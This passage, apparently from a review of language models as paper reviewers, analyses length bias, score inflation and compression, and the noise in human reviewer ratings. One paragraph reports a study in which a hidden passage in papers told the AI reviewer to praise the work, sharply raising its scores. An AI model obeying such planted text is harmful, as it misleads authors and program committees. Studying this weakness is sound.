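With *s* = 1, *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, this false effect is 0.16 points. It falls to 0.06 when *k* is 0.8 and disappears when the ratings contain no noise. If long papers are worse on average, *r* is negative and the error can hide a real preference for length. Anyone who fits the regression therefore also needs an estimate of *k*.

Subtracting the human rating from the model's score and checking whether the difference grows with length is unreliable when the model's scores are compressed. Suppose they rise by only 0.3 points for each point of human rating. The difference then falls by 0.7 points for each point of human rating, so if longer papers have higher ratings, compression pushes the difference down as length increases. This could hide a model's real preference for long papers.

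### Adding text without adding content

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing a text's length without changing its content. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues did this with human evaluators at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They took ten reviews of 200 to 300 words and padded a copy of each to between 600 and 850 words with repeated instructions and text from the paper's abstract. They then randomly split 458 reviewers into two equal groups. One group rated an original review and the other rated a lengthened one.

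Roughly tripling the length of the reviews with useless text raised their average score from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale, an increase of 0.56 points. The evaluators also gave the padded reviews higher marks on each of four narrower criteria, including how well the review supported its claims, although the padding added no support.

Kim and colleagues studied the same question at ICML 2026 without padding any reviews. Each additional 1,000 characters in a review was associated with a rating 0.20 higher from area chairs, on a standardized scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The conference had also randomly assigned some papers to a policy that banned reviewers from using language models. Reviews under the more permissive policy were 250 characters longer on average and rated 0.08 higher. Adjusting for length reduced that difference by 0.04, close to the 0.05 that the regression predicts for 250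 extra characters. But a longer review may contain more useful comments, and Kim and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish that length caused the higher ratings. Goldberg and colleagues can make that claim because they knew that the added text was useless.

Length can affect comparisons between reviews by models and reviews by people. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), all the models tested wrote much longer reviews than human reviewers did, and GPT-5 wrote the longest. If evaluators prefer the GPT-5 reviews, some of that preference could come from length alone. Longer reviews don't imply that the models' scores for papers are too high, because a review's length is separate from the score it gives.

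The padding experiment used human evaluators and short reviews, so its 0.56 points can't be carried over to a model reading a manuscript. None of the studies discussed here pads whole papers with neutral text and has a model score both versions. Ye and colleagues added a hidden passage to whole papers, but it told the model to praise the work. LLM Review's average rating rose from 5.33 to 7.99, which shows how strongly a few persuasive sentences can affect a score. A length test needs filler with no praise, new results or instructions to the model.

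A test of length bias could use three versions of each paper: the first ten pages, the same pages padded with neutral text to the paper's full length, and the full paper. The difference in score between the short and padded versions would measure the effect of length. The difference between the padded version and the full paper would measure the effect of the content that the padding replaced. The short and padded versions have the same merit, so human ratings are unnecessary. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across papers, 200 papers would be enough to measure the average length effect to within about 0.14 points. However, padding makes a paper harder to read, so a model that rewards length might show no overall change if it also rightly marks the padded version down for clarity.

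### Longer proposals in pairwise comparisons

Chen and colleagues tested the role of length in pairwise comparisons directly, by checking how often the longer research proposal won in Ideation Arena, a platform where experts and model judges compared machine-written proposals. They used only pairs from systems rated within 100 points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, the stronger of two such systems should win at most 64% of the time.

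| Criterion | Experts chose the longer proposal | Model judges chose the longer proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

The experts also chose the longer proposal more often than not, so 58.9% alone doesn't show a clear bias in the models. On overall quality, the models chose the longer proposal only three percentage points more often than the experts did. They favored length about six points more than the experts on novelty and significance, and almost six points less on feasibility. The models' figures leave out ties. If the experts' figures include them, the experts' preference for long proposals is stronger than the table shows.

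The experts may have preferred longer proposals because of a bias, like that of the evaluators at NeurIPS, or because longer proposals were better. Chen and colleagues found that low-ranked systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a full proposal. Experts also judged specificity by the amount of concrete technical detail, and details such as loss functions and evaluation metrics make a proposal longer.

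Chen and colleagues then added a length term to the Bradley-Terry model that they had fitted to the experts' votes. With λ now standing for the advantage of length in a comparison, it becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta_i-\beta_j+\lambda(\ln L_i-\ln L_j)]}}$$

where β is the quality of the system that wrote the proposal and *L* is the proposal's length in characters. The fit estimates how much length helps and ranks the systems as if their proposals were equally long. For overall quality, the adjusted ranking of the 24 systems had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the original. The correlation was lowest for specificity, at 0.75. That is what one would expect if the adjustment removed some real merit along with any bias, because a more specific proposal usually has to be longer.

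This method doesn't transfer directly to a pool of research papers. In Ideation Arena, each system wrote many proposals of different lengths, so the fit could separate the system's quality from the effect of length. A paper has only one length, so for any λ, adding λ ln *L*<sub>i</sub> to each paper's β<sub>i</sub> and then setting λ to zero leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore can't show whether a long paper won because of its quality or its length. Position is easier because the same paper can appear in either slot. To estimate λ for papers, a researcher has to show the judge some papers at two different lengths or use human ratings, which are noisy.

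Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, use a more general version of the length term to rate chatbots. A chatbot's rating in a given comparison is its base rating plus an adjustment for each feature of its answer, such as length, position or readability, and each feature has the same weight for all chatbots. They fitted the weights to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbot answers, and to model verdicts from the WildBench benchmark.

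The average difference in length raised the longer response's rating by 41 points with human judges and 48 with model judges. By comparison, the best chatbot in Chatbot Arena was rated 50 points above the tenth best. Position shifted ratings by about 3 points with human judges and 38 with model judges. In these data, both human and model judges favored longer responses, but position bias was mostly confined to models.

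The fitted weight on length was 252 for model judges and 131 for human judges, so the same gap in length counted almost twice as much with models. The totals for length were still similar because the answers in the WildBench comparisons differed less in length. The human and model judges saw different questions and answers, which could explain some of the difference in weights.

Dekoninck and colleagues call this effect a bias, but they estimate it from existing votes without changing the length of any answer. As with the trend for manuscripts, if longer answers are more complete, the length weight includes some of the value of completeness. Subtracting the length term from a rating then penalizes useful detail as well as padding. Using a single weight also means that an extra paragraph gets the same adjustment whether it adds a proof or repeats the introduction.

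### Cutting papers to a common length

A simpler approach is to limit how much of each paper the judge sees. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025 and kept at most the first ten pages of each, to reduce length bias and save money. GPT-5-mini then made 20,000 pairwise comparisons. The resulting ranking had an AUC of 0.708 against the conference's decisions, so the first ten pages contain enough information for a useful ranking. The researchers did not test how much the cut reduced length bias.

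A ten-page limit cuts the references and appendices from most conference papers. Appendices often contain full proofs, further experiments and the settings needed to repeat the work. A theoretical paper with its main proof in an appendix could therefore lose the best evidence for its claims, while a paper with a weak appendix could benefit. Papers still differ in length under the limit, because some are shorter than ten pages and ten pages of dense text contain more tokens than ten pages with large figures.

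Removing only the references seems safer, since a long bibliography adds many tokens but little direct evidence of quality. When Gao and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, the model's accuracy in pairwise comparisons rose from 57% to 66%, but they tested only 96 pairs, so the gain was about nine pairs. The average error in overall scores rose from 3.26 to 3.37 points when the model gave a score directly, but fell from 3.74 to 3.70 when it reasoned through the paper first. Gao and colleagues suggest that shorter inputs may reduce length bias, but these figures measure agreement with reviewers and don't show whether the link between length and score weakened.

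Giving the judge only the abstract removes almost all the variation in length, but also almost all the evidence. Epstein and colleagues compared abstracts with full text on 100 papers, checking how many of the papers the judge placed closest to the acceptance line were also borderline according to the human scores and decisions. When they counted 20% of papers as borderline, the overlap was about 40% with full text and 30% with abstracts, a difference of two papers out of 20. The overlap expected by chance was 20%. When they counted half of all papers as borderline, the overlap was 70% with full text and 66% with abstracts. Full text consistently did better, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

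As a compromise, Epstein and colleagues suggest ranking all papers by their abstracts, then using the full text only for those near the acceptance line. This saves money, but it lets length affect the scores of the papers whose outcomes are most sensitive to small shifts. Keeping the ten-page limit in the second stage would reduce that risk. An area chair or another reader could then check the appendix when a borderline paper depends on it.

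## How raw model scores differ from human scores

GPT-4o-mini gave a 7 to the rejected ICLR 2025 paper on word embeddings that all three human reviewers had rated 1. It wrote that the methodology "appears sound" and recommended a clearer presentation and a deeper analysis. When Huang and Zhou included three papers on similar topics in the prompt, with their human ratings of 5, 3 and 3, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the paper might fall short of the best of the three in innovation and impact, but still gave it a 7.

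When Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o-mini on the whole conference, only 1.8% of its scores fell below 7. Although the prompt defined 7 and 8 as scores for solid papers with minor issues, a 7 was a low score for this model and did not indicate a good paper.

### Level, spread, ties and separation

Model scores can differ from human scores in four ways. They can be higher on average (inflation) or closer together (compression). A model can also give many papers the same score, which leaves those papers unranked against each other. Finally, its scores can fail to separate good papers from bad ones, in which case their AUC is low.

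In the invented example below, each judge has only one of these problems. The conference accepted papers A, B and C and rejected the rest.

| Scores from | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | Standard deviation | Tied pairs (of 15) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inflated judge | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
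| Compressed judge | 6.75 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Judge with ties | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Judge with poor separation | 4.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.56 |

Subtracting 1.5 from every score would correct the inflated judge, and doubling each score's distance from 5 would correct the compressed one. No rule for converting scores can correct the last two, because any such rule leaves tied papers tied and cannot be used to identify paper D's 7.5 as a mistake.

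GPT-4o-mini's direct scores for the 232 papers in Huang and Zhou's study averaged 2.13 points above the reviewers' ratings, and their standard deviation was 0.74, compared with 2.16 for the reviewers. The model used only five different scores, and 87 papers shared the highest one. If it gave only whole numbers, the averages imply that the highest score was an 8 and that more than half of the papers got a 7. Nearly half of all possible pairs of papers would then be tied.

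Because 87 papers tied for the top score, the model's scores can't identify a top 20. Huang and Zhou's sorting method happened to put 20 papers first that reviewers had all rated below 6. When they broke the ties at random instead, an average of 61% of the top 20 had ratings of 6 or higher, compared with 40% of the whole sample. The top score therefore carried some information about quality.

Scoring each paper several times and averaging the results can break some ties. With five runs instead of one, the rank correlation with reviewers' ratings rose from 0.396 to 0.482, although the gain could also come from averaging out random variation. Averaging does not reduce inflation, because the scores are too high in every run.

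A model can inflate scores slightly and still rank papers poorly. On the same 232 papers and with the same direct-scoring prompt, GPT-oss-120B inflated scores by only 0.99 points, but its rank correlation with reviewers was 0.194, less than half of GPT-4o-mini's 0.422. Llama 3.3-70B inflated scores by 3.42 points and had a rank correlation of about zero.

### Inflation across twelve models

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a benchmark from May 2026, compares twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR 2023, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2022. Most of the models gave higher scores than the reviewers. Llama 3.3-70B's scores were higher by an average of 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022.

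GPT-5.4, by contrast, averaged 0.45 points below the reviewers on ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below on ICLR 2025, and GPT-5.4-mini scored below them at all three conferences. Both models were released in 2026, but so was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the same month as GPT-5.4, and its scores were among the most generous.

The models also differed in how often they gave high scores. Llama 3.3-70B gave an 8 or a 10 to 97% of the ICLR 2025 papers, and GPT-5.4 did so for 4%. GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them an 8 or a 10, even though the conference had singled out about half of these papers for a talk or a spotlight.

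The choice of papers affects all of these averages. About three-quarters of the benchmark's ICLR 2025 papers had been accepted, a far larger share than at the conference. If a model gives every paper a 7, its scores will look very inflated on weak papers and hardly inflated on strong ones. This may partly explain why Llama 3.3-70B's inflation was 1.81 points on the benchmark but 3.42 in Huang and Zhou's sample from the same conference, where only 40% of the papers had ratings of 6 or more. The two studies also used different prompts, and Huang and Zhou gave the model only abstracts.

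The same caution applies to GPT-5.4. If it tends to underrate the best papers, its average on a typical set of submissions could be closer to the reviewers' average, or even above it. But in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's ICLR 2026 test, GPT-5.4's median score for rejected papers was only 4, so it can be strict with weak papers too.

An average difference near zero can also hide large errors. Even in research areas where the benchmark's models were close to the reviewers on average, the models scored individual ICLR 2025 papers from about 2 points too low to 4 points too high.

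### Why weak papers gain the most

Compression makes inflation depend on a paper's quality. Suppose a model's average score for papers with human rating *h* is *a* + *ch*, where *c* is less than 1. Its inflation is then

$$(a + ch) - h = a - (1-c)h$$

which shrinks as the human rating rises. With *a* = 5.6 and *c* = 0.3, a paper that reviewers rated 3 would get a 6.5 from the model, and a paper they rated 8 would get an 8. The first paper gains 3.5 points and the second gains nothing.

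Alharbi (2026) found an extreme case of this in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, scored 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Reviewers' ratings averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models read only the text, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 in all three groups. They therefore scored clear rejections about 3.7 points higher than reviewers did, and clear acceptances about 0.3 points higher.

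In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a less extreme version of this pattern with GPT-5-mini. On 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, the model's scores averaged 6.86 and the human reviewers' averaged 5.70. Among the ICLR papers, the model scored those with a mean human rating of 3.5 about 2.5 points higher than the reviewers did, and those with a mean of 7.5 about 0.3 points lower.

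Even a perfect judge would produce some of this pattern. Human ratings are noisy, so some papers get low ratings partly through bad luck, and a perfect judge would score them higher. But noise could explain averages as flat as Alharbi's only if the reviewers' ratings were almost entirely noise.

A paper's field predicts score inflation less reliably than its quality does. On ICLR 2023 papers, the twelve models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* generally inflated scores for theory and optimization papers less than for others. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's scores for ICLR papers in those two fields were among the most inflated. Anyone correcting scores by field would have to measure the inflation separately for the model and prompt in use.

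### The gap between accepted and rejected papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, from August 2026, compares human and model scores for 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers (21 accepted, 29 rejected). The human scores averaged 4.3, GPT-5's averaged 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout's and Qwen3-VL-235B's each averaged 7.9.

A narrower range of scores can by itself shrink the gap between accepted and rejected papers, so the table also shows each gap divided by the typical standard deviation of scores within the two groups.

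| Scores from | Accepted minus rejected | Standard deviation within groups | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.03 | 0.25 | −0.1 |

Within each group, GPT-5's scores varied nearly as much as the reviewers' mean ratings did, so its smaller gap between accepted and rejected papers mostly shows that it separated them less well than the reviewers did. Stretching its scores would not correct this. The other two models barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, and their rank correlations with the mean human ratings were close to zero (0.09 for Qwen3-VL and −0.02 for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5). Fifty papers give only rough estimates, but the difference between GPT-5 and the other two models is large.

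Human reviewers have an advantage in this comparison because their ratings informed the area chairs' recommendations, and so helped create the gap shown in the table. The models' scores did not influence those recommendations.

The models and reviewers also used different scales. The models' prompt described a NeurIPS-style scale from 1 to 10, where the lowest score in favor of acceptance is 5. On the ICLR 2026 scale, it is 6. Near the acceptance line, this difference should have made the models' scores lower than the reviewers', so it can't explain why they were higher. However, the models were also instructed to use the two borderline scores, 4 and 5, sparingly, so a model leaning slightly towards acceptance may have given a 6 or more.

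### More input and higher scores

Alharbi also had both models score the papers with their figures included. Qwen2.5-VL's averages rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, to between 7.5 and 8.1, and Pixtral-Large's rose by 0.1 to 0.2. Scores rose in every group, including the clear rejections.

The models gave higher scores when they saw the figures, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because good figures can be a merit. But they also detected fewer errors. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. With figures, Qwen2.5-VL's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral-Large's from 18% to 14%.

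Huang and Zhou's paper summaries, which had lowered agreement with reviewers, also raised GPT-4o-mini's scores. Under direct scoring, the model's scores were inflated by 2.13 points when it read only abstracts, and by 2.55 or 2.70 points when it also read a summary, depending on the kind of summary. A correction based on one kind of input may therefore be too small or too large for another.

### Possible causes

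Researchers have suggested that models inflate or compress scores because training makes them agreeable, because they tend to output certain numbers, or because of how the prompt is worded. Of the studies discussed here, only those on prompt wording include a direct test on research papers.

The first explanation is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. If people prefer praise, a model could learn to praise papers too. Llama 4 Scout fits this explanation, since 47 of its 50 ICLR 2026 reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Its reviews were about four times as long as the human ones, which gave it more chances to use such phrases. But GPT-5's reviews were even longer, and only 16 of 50 contained them. These counts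 show that some models write positively, but they don't show that preference training is the reason.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, suggest that preference training could also cause compression, because human raters avoid extreme scores and models may learn to do the same. Their evidence comes from clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment and score from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved it, and a 4 to 60 of them. It also gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

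Part of this compression is unavoidable, because a wrong score can only be too low for a drawing that deserves a 5 and too high for one that deserves a 0. But GPT-5's score was too close to the middle on 34% of drawings, compared with 26% for an image model trained on scored clock drawings, so GPT-5 had some compression beyond the unavoidable part.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two other explanations. They removed the medical language from the prompt in case it was making GPT-5 cautious, but the scores remained compressed and became less accurate. Adding 30 scored examples raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52%, but the share of correct 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Neither experiment tests the effect of preference training, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison.

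These studies also don't test whether models prefer certain numbers. Huang and Zhou cite earlier work that found such preferences in model judges, and GPT-4o-mini's many 7s and 8s are consistent with this. But a lenient judge would give the same scores, since the prompt reserved 7 and 8 for papers worth accepting. Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best score, would distinguish the two explanations. A model that favors the number 7 would keep giving it even though it would now mean a poor paper, while a lenient model would switch to 3s and 4s.

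Zhu and colleagues tested prompt wording by having GPT-5-mini score the same ICLR 2023 papers with three prompts. One included a reference paper for each possible score, another left these out, and the third told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the share of papers that got each score.

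| Prompt | Scored 3 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Scored 8 | Mean score | Chance that two papers tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 | 38% |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 | 53% |
| Critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 | 56% |

The prompt's wording clearly affects how high the scores are. The mean score under the critical prompt was one point lower than under the prompt with reference papers and 1.5 points lower than under the prompt without them. GPT-5-mini still gave 80% of papers a 6 or more, although the conference had rejected about half of the ICLR papers in the study. The critical prompt mostly produced 6s where the other prompts produced 8s, so the scores were lower but more papers tied. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether it changed how well the scores separated good papers from bad ones.

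Models' scores differ even when the prompt wording is the same. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* gave every model the same instructions for a given conference, including to use the full range of the scale and to avoid clustering around the middle. Llama 3.3-70B gave nearly every ICLR 2025 paper at least an 8, while GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them a score that high.

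## What human reviewer scores measure and how noisy they are

Before correcting a model's scores, a researcher has to decide whether they should match individual reviewers' ratings, a paper's mean rating, or the conference's decision. These have different distributions. Suppose four ICLR 2025 reviewers give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 8. Each rating is one of six allowed values, but their mean is 5.5, which isn't an allowed rating, and the decision is either accept or reject. Means also vary less than single ratings, because a very high or low mean requires several reviewers to agree.

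Using the median or the most common rating instead of the mean makes little difference. Huang and Zhou tried all three on their 232 papers, and the order of the five scoring methods by rank correlation stayed the same.

### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* measures how far reviewers of the same paper agree. Write the rating that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + q_i + e_{ij}$$

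where μ is the average rating, *q*<sub>i</sub> is how far above or below average reviewers in general would rate the paper, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is this reviewer's departure from that shared view. The departure includes harshness, taste, expertise and plain mistakes. The shared part isn't quite the same as merit, because if most reviewers overrate fashionable topics, *q* includes that too.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from *q*:

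$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between papers is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers of the same paper. Huang and Zhou calculate it as 0.327 for the 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions that were not withdrawn. About two-thirds of the variation therefore comes from differences between reviewers of the same paper.

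Averaging *k* ratings leaves the variance of *q* unchanged and divides the variance of *e* by *k*, if the reviewers' departures are independent. The intraclass correlation of the mean is then

$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The papers had 4.05 reviewers on average, so the reliability of a paper's mean score is (4.05 × 0.327)/(1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 0.663. A reliability of 0.9 would take 19 reviewers per paper.

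### Choosing the distribution to match

Under the same model, the variance of mean ratings is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* = 0.327 + 0.673/4.05 = 0.493 times the variance of single ratings, so their standard deviation is √0.493, or about 0.70, times as large. The ICLR 2025 means had a standard deviation of 1.16, which implies about 1.65 for single ratings.

| Target | Standard deviation | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
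| One reviewer's rating | about 1.65 | imitating an additional reviewer |
| Mean of about four ratings | 1.16 | reproducing the spread of papers' mean ratings |
| Shared part, *q* | about 0.94 | estimating a paper's mean rating with the least error |

Matching a model's scores to the wrong row gives the wrong number of extreme scores. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 1.6% of papers have a mean rating at least 2.5 points above average. A model whose scores match single ratings would put 6.5% of papers that high. Quantile matching forces model scores into a chosen distribution, so it still requires choosing which row to match.

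The last row shows how much a model's scores should be compressed. Even a perfect judge's scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.94, compared with 1.16 for the reviewers' means. A calibrated model therefore usually can't both match the reviewers' spread and have the smallest average error. If the target is the acceptance decision, there is no spread to match, and the researcher needs a cut-off or a probability of acceptance instead.

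### The ceiling on agreement

Noise in the reviewers' means also limits how well any model can agree with them. The best realistic judge would return *q* for every paper. Its correlation with the mean rating would be

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2/k}} = \sqrt{r_k}$$

which is about 0.81 for ICLR 2025 (Huang and Zhou report 0.815). Only a judge that could predict the particular reviewers' departures, for example by reading their reviews, could expect to do better. The derivation is for ordinary correlation. For bell-shaped scores, the equivalent rank correlation is slightly lower, at about 0.80.

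On the full pool, direct scoring by GPT-4o-mini had a rank correlation of 0.204 with reviewers' scores, a quarter of the ceiling. Noisy human ratings therefore explain only a small part of its poor result.

The ceiling depends on how widely scores vary in the sample. The scores of Huang and Zhou's 232 papers have a standard deviation of 2.16, so the same amount of noise matters less, and they put the ceiling at 0.951. This is probably a little high, because they chose papers by their observed mean scores, and some papers reach an extreme mean partly through luck. Allowing for this selection lowers the ceiling to about 0.93.

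### Whether reviewers are independent

The calculation also assumes that each reviewer's deviation is independent of the others'. The public ICLR 2025 ratings are from after the rebuttal, by which time reviewers could have moved their scores towards each other's. If they did, the intraclass correlation overstates how well a new set of reviewers would reproduce the scores.

Reviewers agree much less in the 2026 ratings, which date from before the rebuttal. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.180 between reviewers of the same paper, across 112,180 pairs. With 3.9 reviews per paper, the mean rating has a reliability of 0.46, which limits any other score's correlation with it to about 0.68. The rating scale and the pool of papers also changed between the two years, so the rebuttal may not explain the whole difference.

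At NeurIPS 2014, the program chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' mean scores. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, it estimates a variance of 1.28 for the part of a score that reviewers share and 1.27 for the part that reflects each reviewer's own opinion.

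Given these variances, the expected correlation between the means of three reviewers is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider the figures consistent because 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) is 0.50, but that is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. Reviewers on the same committee seem to have agreed with each other for reasons that the other committee didn't share, perhaps because they discussed the papers. The observed correlation implies a ceiling of √0.55, or 0.74, rather than the 0.87 that the variances alone would suggest. The 0.815 for ICLR 2025 is probably too high for the same reason.

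### One reviewer as the baseline

A ceiling describes a perfect judge, so a human reviewer is a more practical comparison. On ICLR 2025, Huang and Zhou compared one reviewer with the mean of the others and found a rank correlation of 0.445 and a kappa of 0.341. The model above predicts nearly the same correlation:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/(k-1)}} = \frac{0.327}{\sqrt{0.327+0.673/3.05}} = 0.44$$

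GPT-4o-mini's 0.204 is less than half of that, even though its target, the mean of all the reviewers, was slightly easier. The 232 papers are much easier to tell apart. By the same reasoning, one reviewer would reach about 0.78 on them, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 0.422.

A model can score higher than human reviewers when agreement is measured by distance from the mean human rating. *Style over Substance?* (2026) held out one reviewer for each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then compared that reviewer and three models with the mean of the remaining reviewers. Its alignment score is 1 minus the absolute difference from that mean, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. The held-out reviewers scored 0.835, compared with 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

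Claude's result does not show that it judges papers better than a reviewer does. Single reviewers are noisy, so a judge that gave every paper the average rating would also beat them on this measure. With a correlation of 0.18 between reviewers and three reviewers left in the reference, this constant judge's typical error would be about 0.64 times the held-out reviewer's, and its alignment would be about 0.89, slightly above Claude's.

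*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's average distance from each reviewer with the average distance between pairs of reviewers. This removes the advantage a model gets from being compared with the reviewers' average, but a constant score is still closer to the reviewers than they are to each other whenever the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. The paper also reports rank correlation, which would reveal a judge that gave every paper the same score.

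### Ratings and later citations

Agreement with reviewers is useful only to the extent that their scores predict something that matters. Citations are one imperfect way to check this. Among 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between review scores and citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones.

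Huang and Zhou found a much stronger link, 0.568, across 126 of the ICLR 2025 papers they studied. The link was 0.430 among accepted papers and 0.408 among rejected ones. Their sample has unusually many papers with extreme ratings and includes only papers with at least one citation, so the link could be weaker across a whole conference. A model that matches reviewers' scores may therefore learn to screen out weak papers without learning which accepted papers will matter.

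### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Conference organizers have tried to reduce reviewer noise since long before language models. Their statistical methods split a reviewer's departure into a fixed offset *b*<sub>j</sub>, for harshness or leniency, and an opinion about the particular paper:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + q_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

If a reviewer scores several papers lower than the other reviewers do, the fit counts some of the difference as harshness and raises that reviewer's scores. John Platt, who chaired NeurIPS in 2006, used a form of least squares that keeps the estimated offsets small when there is little evidence for them. Later chairs used Bayesian versions, and a 2017 method also used reviewers' stated confidence.

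The corrections have to be conservative because each reviewer reads only a few papers. NeurIPS 2014 had about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers, or roughly four each. If a reviewer's four scores average one point below the norm, Cortes and Lawrence's estimated variances imply an offset of only about 0.3 to 0.4 points, depending on how much the other reviews reveal about those papers. The rest of the gap could come from bad papers or honest disagreement.

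Even a perfect correction for reviewers' harshness or leniency would remove little of the noise, because most disagreement between reviewers is about individual papers. Reviewers' offsets had a variance of 0.24, about 9% of the total, and removing them raises the intraclass correlation of a single score from 0.46 to 0.50. The correction can still matter a great deal to an author who happened to get two harsh reviewers.

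### Differences between research areas

The same rating may also lead to different decisions depending on a paper's topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, sorted by topic. Among papers with a mean rating near 5.0, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

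Xu and colleagues stress that this eightfold ratio is the largest they found, not a typical one. It also pools six years of data. Between 2024 and 2026, the rating needed for acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points, depending on the area, so a topic with most of its papers in 2026 would seem to get lenient treatment. Within 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at the same rating was 6.2 percentage points.

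Chance could produce much of that smaller gap. If every topic had 100 papers at that rating and a true acceptance rate of 40%, the median gap would still be about 4.7 points. A joint test gives better evidence that topics differ, because predictions of acceptance from rating and year improved when topic was added (*p* = 0.028 when each paper counted once). So topics probably do differ, but the typical size of the difference is uncertain.

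The difference in acceptance rates between fields doesn't show that reviewers in some fields are harsher, because area chairs may apply different standards or papers may differ in ways that the mean rating misses. When Xu and colleagues rescaled ratings to have the same mean and spread in every area, 79% of the differences in acceptance rates remained, so harsher scoring is unlikely to be the main cause.

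Model judges add their own differences between research areas. Qin and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score ICLR 2024 papers, then converted the scores to have the same overall mean and spread as the human reviewers' mean scores. The differences between areas remained. Converting scores separately for each area would correct the averages, but it would also copy any leniency among that area's reviewers and require many scored papers from each area.

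### Using a model to calibrate reviewers

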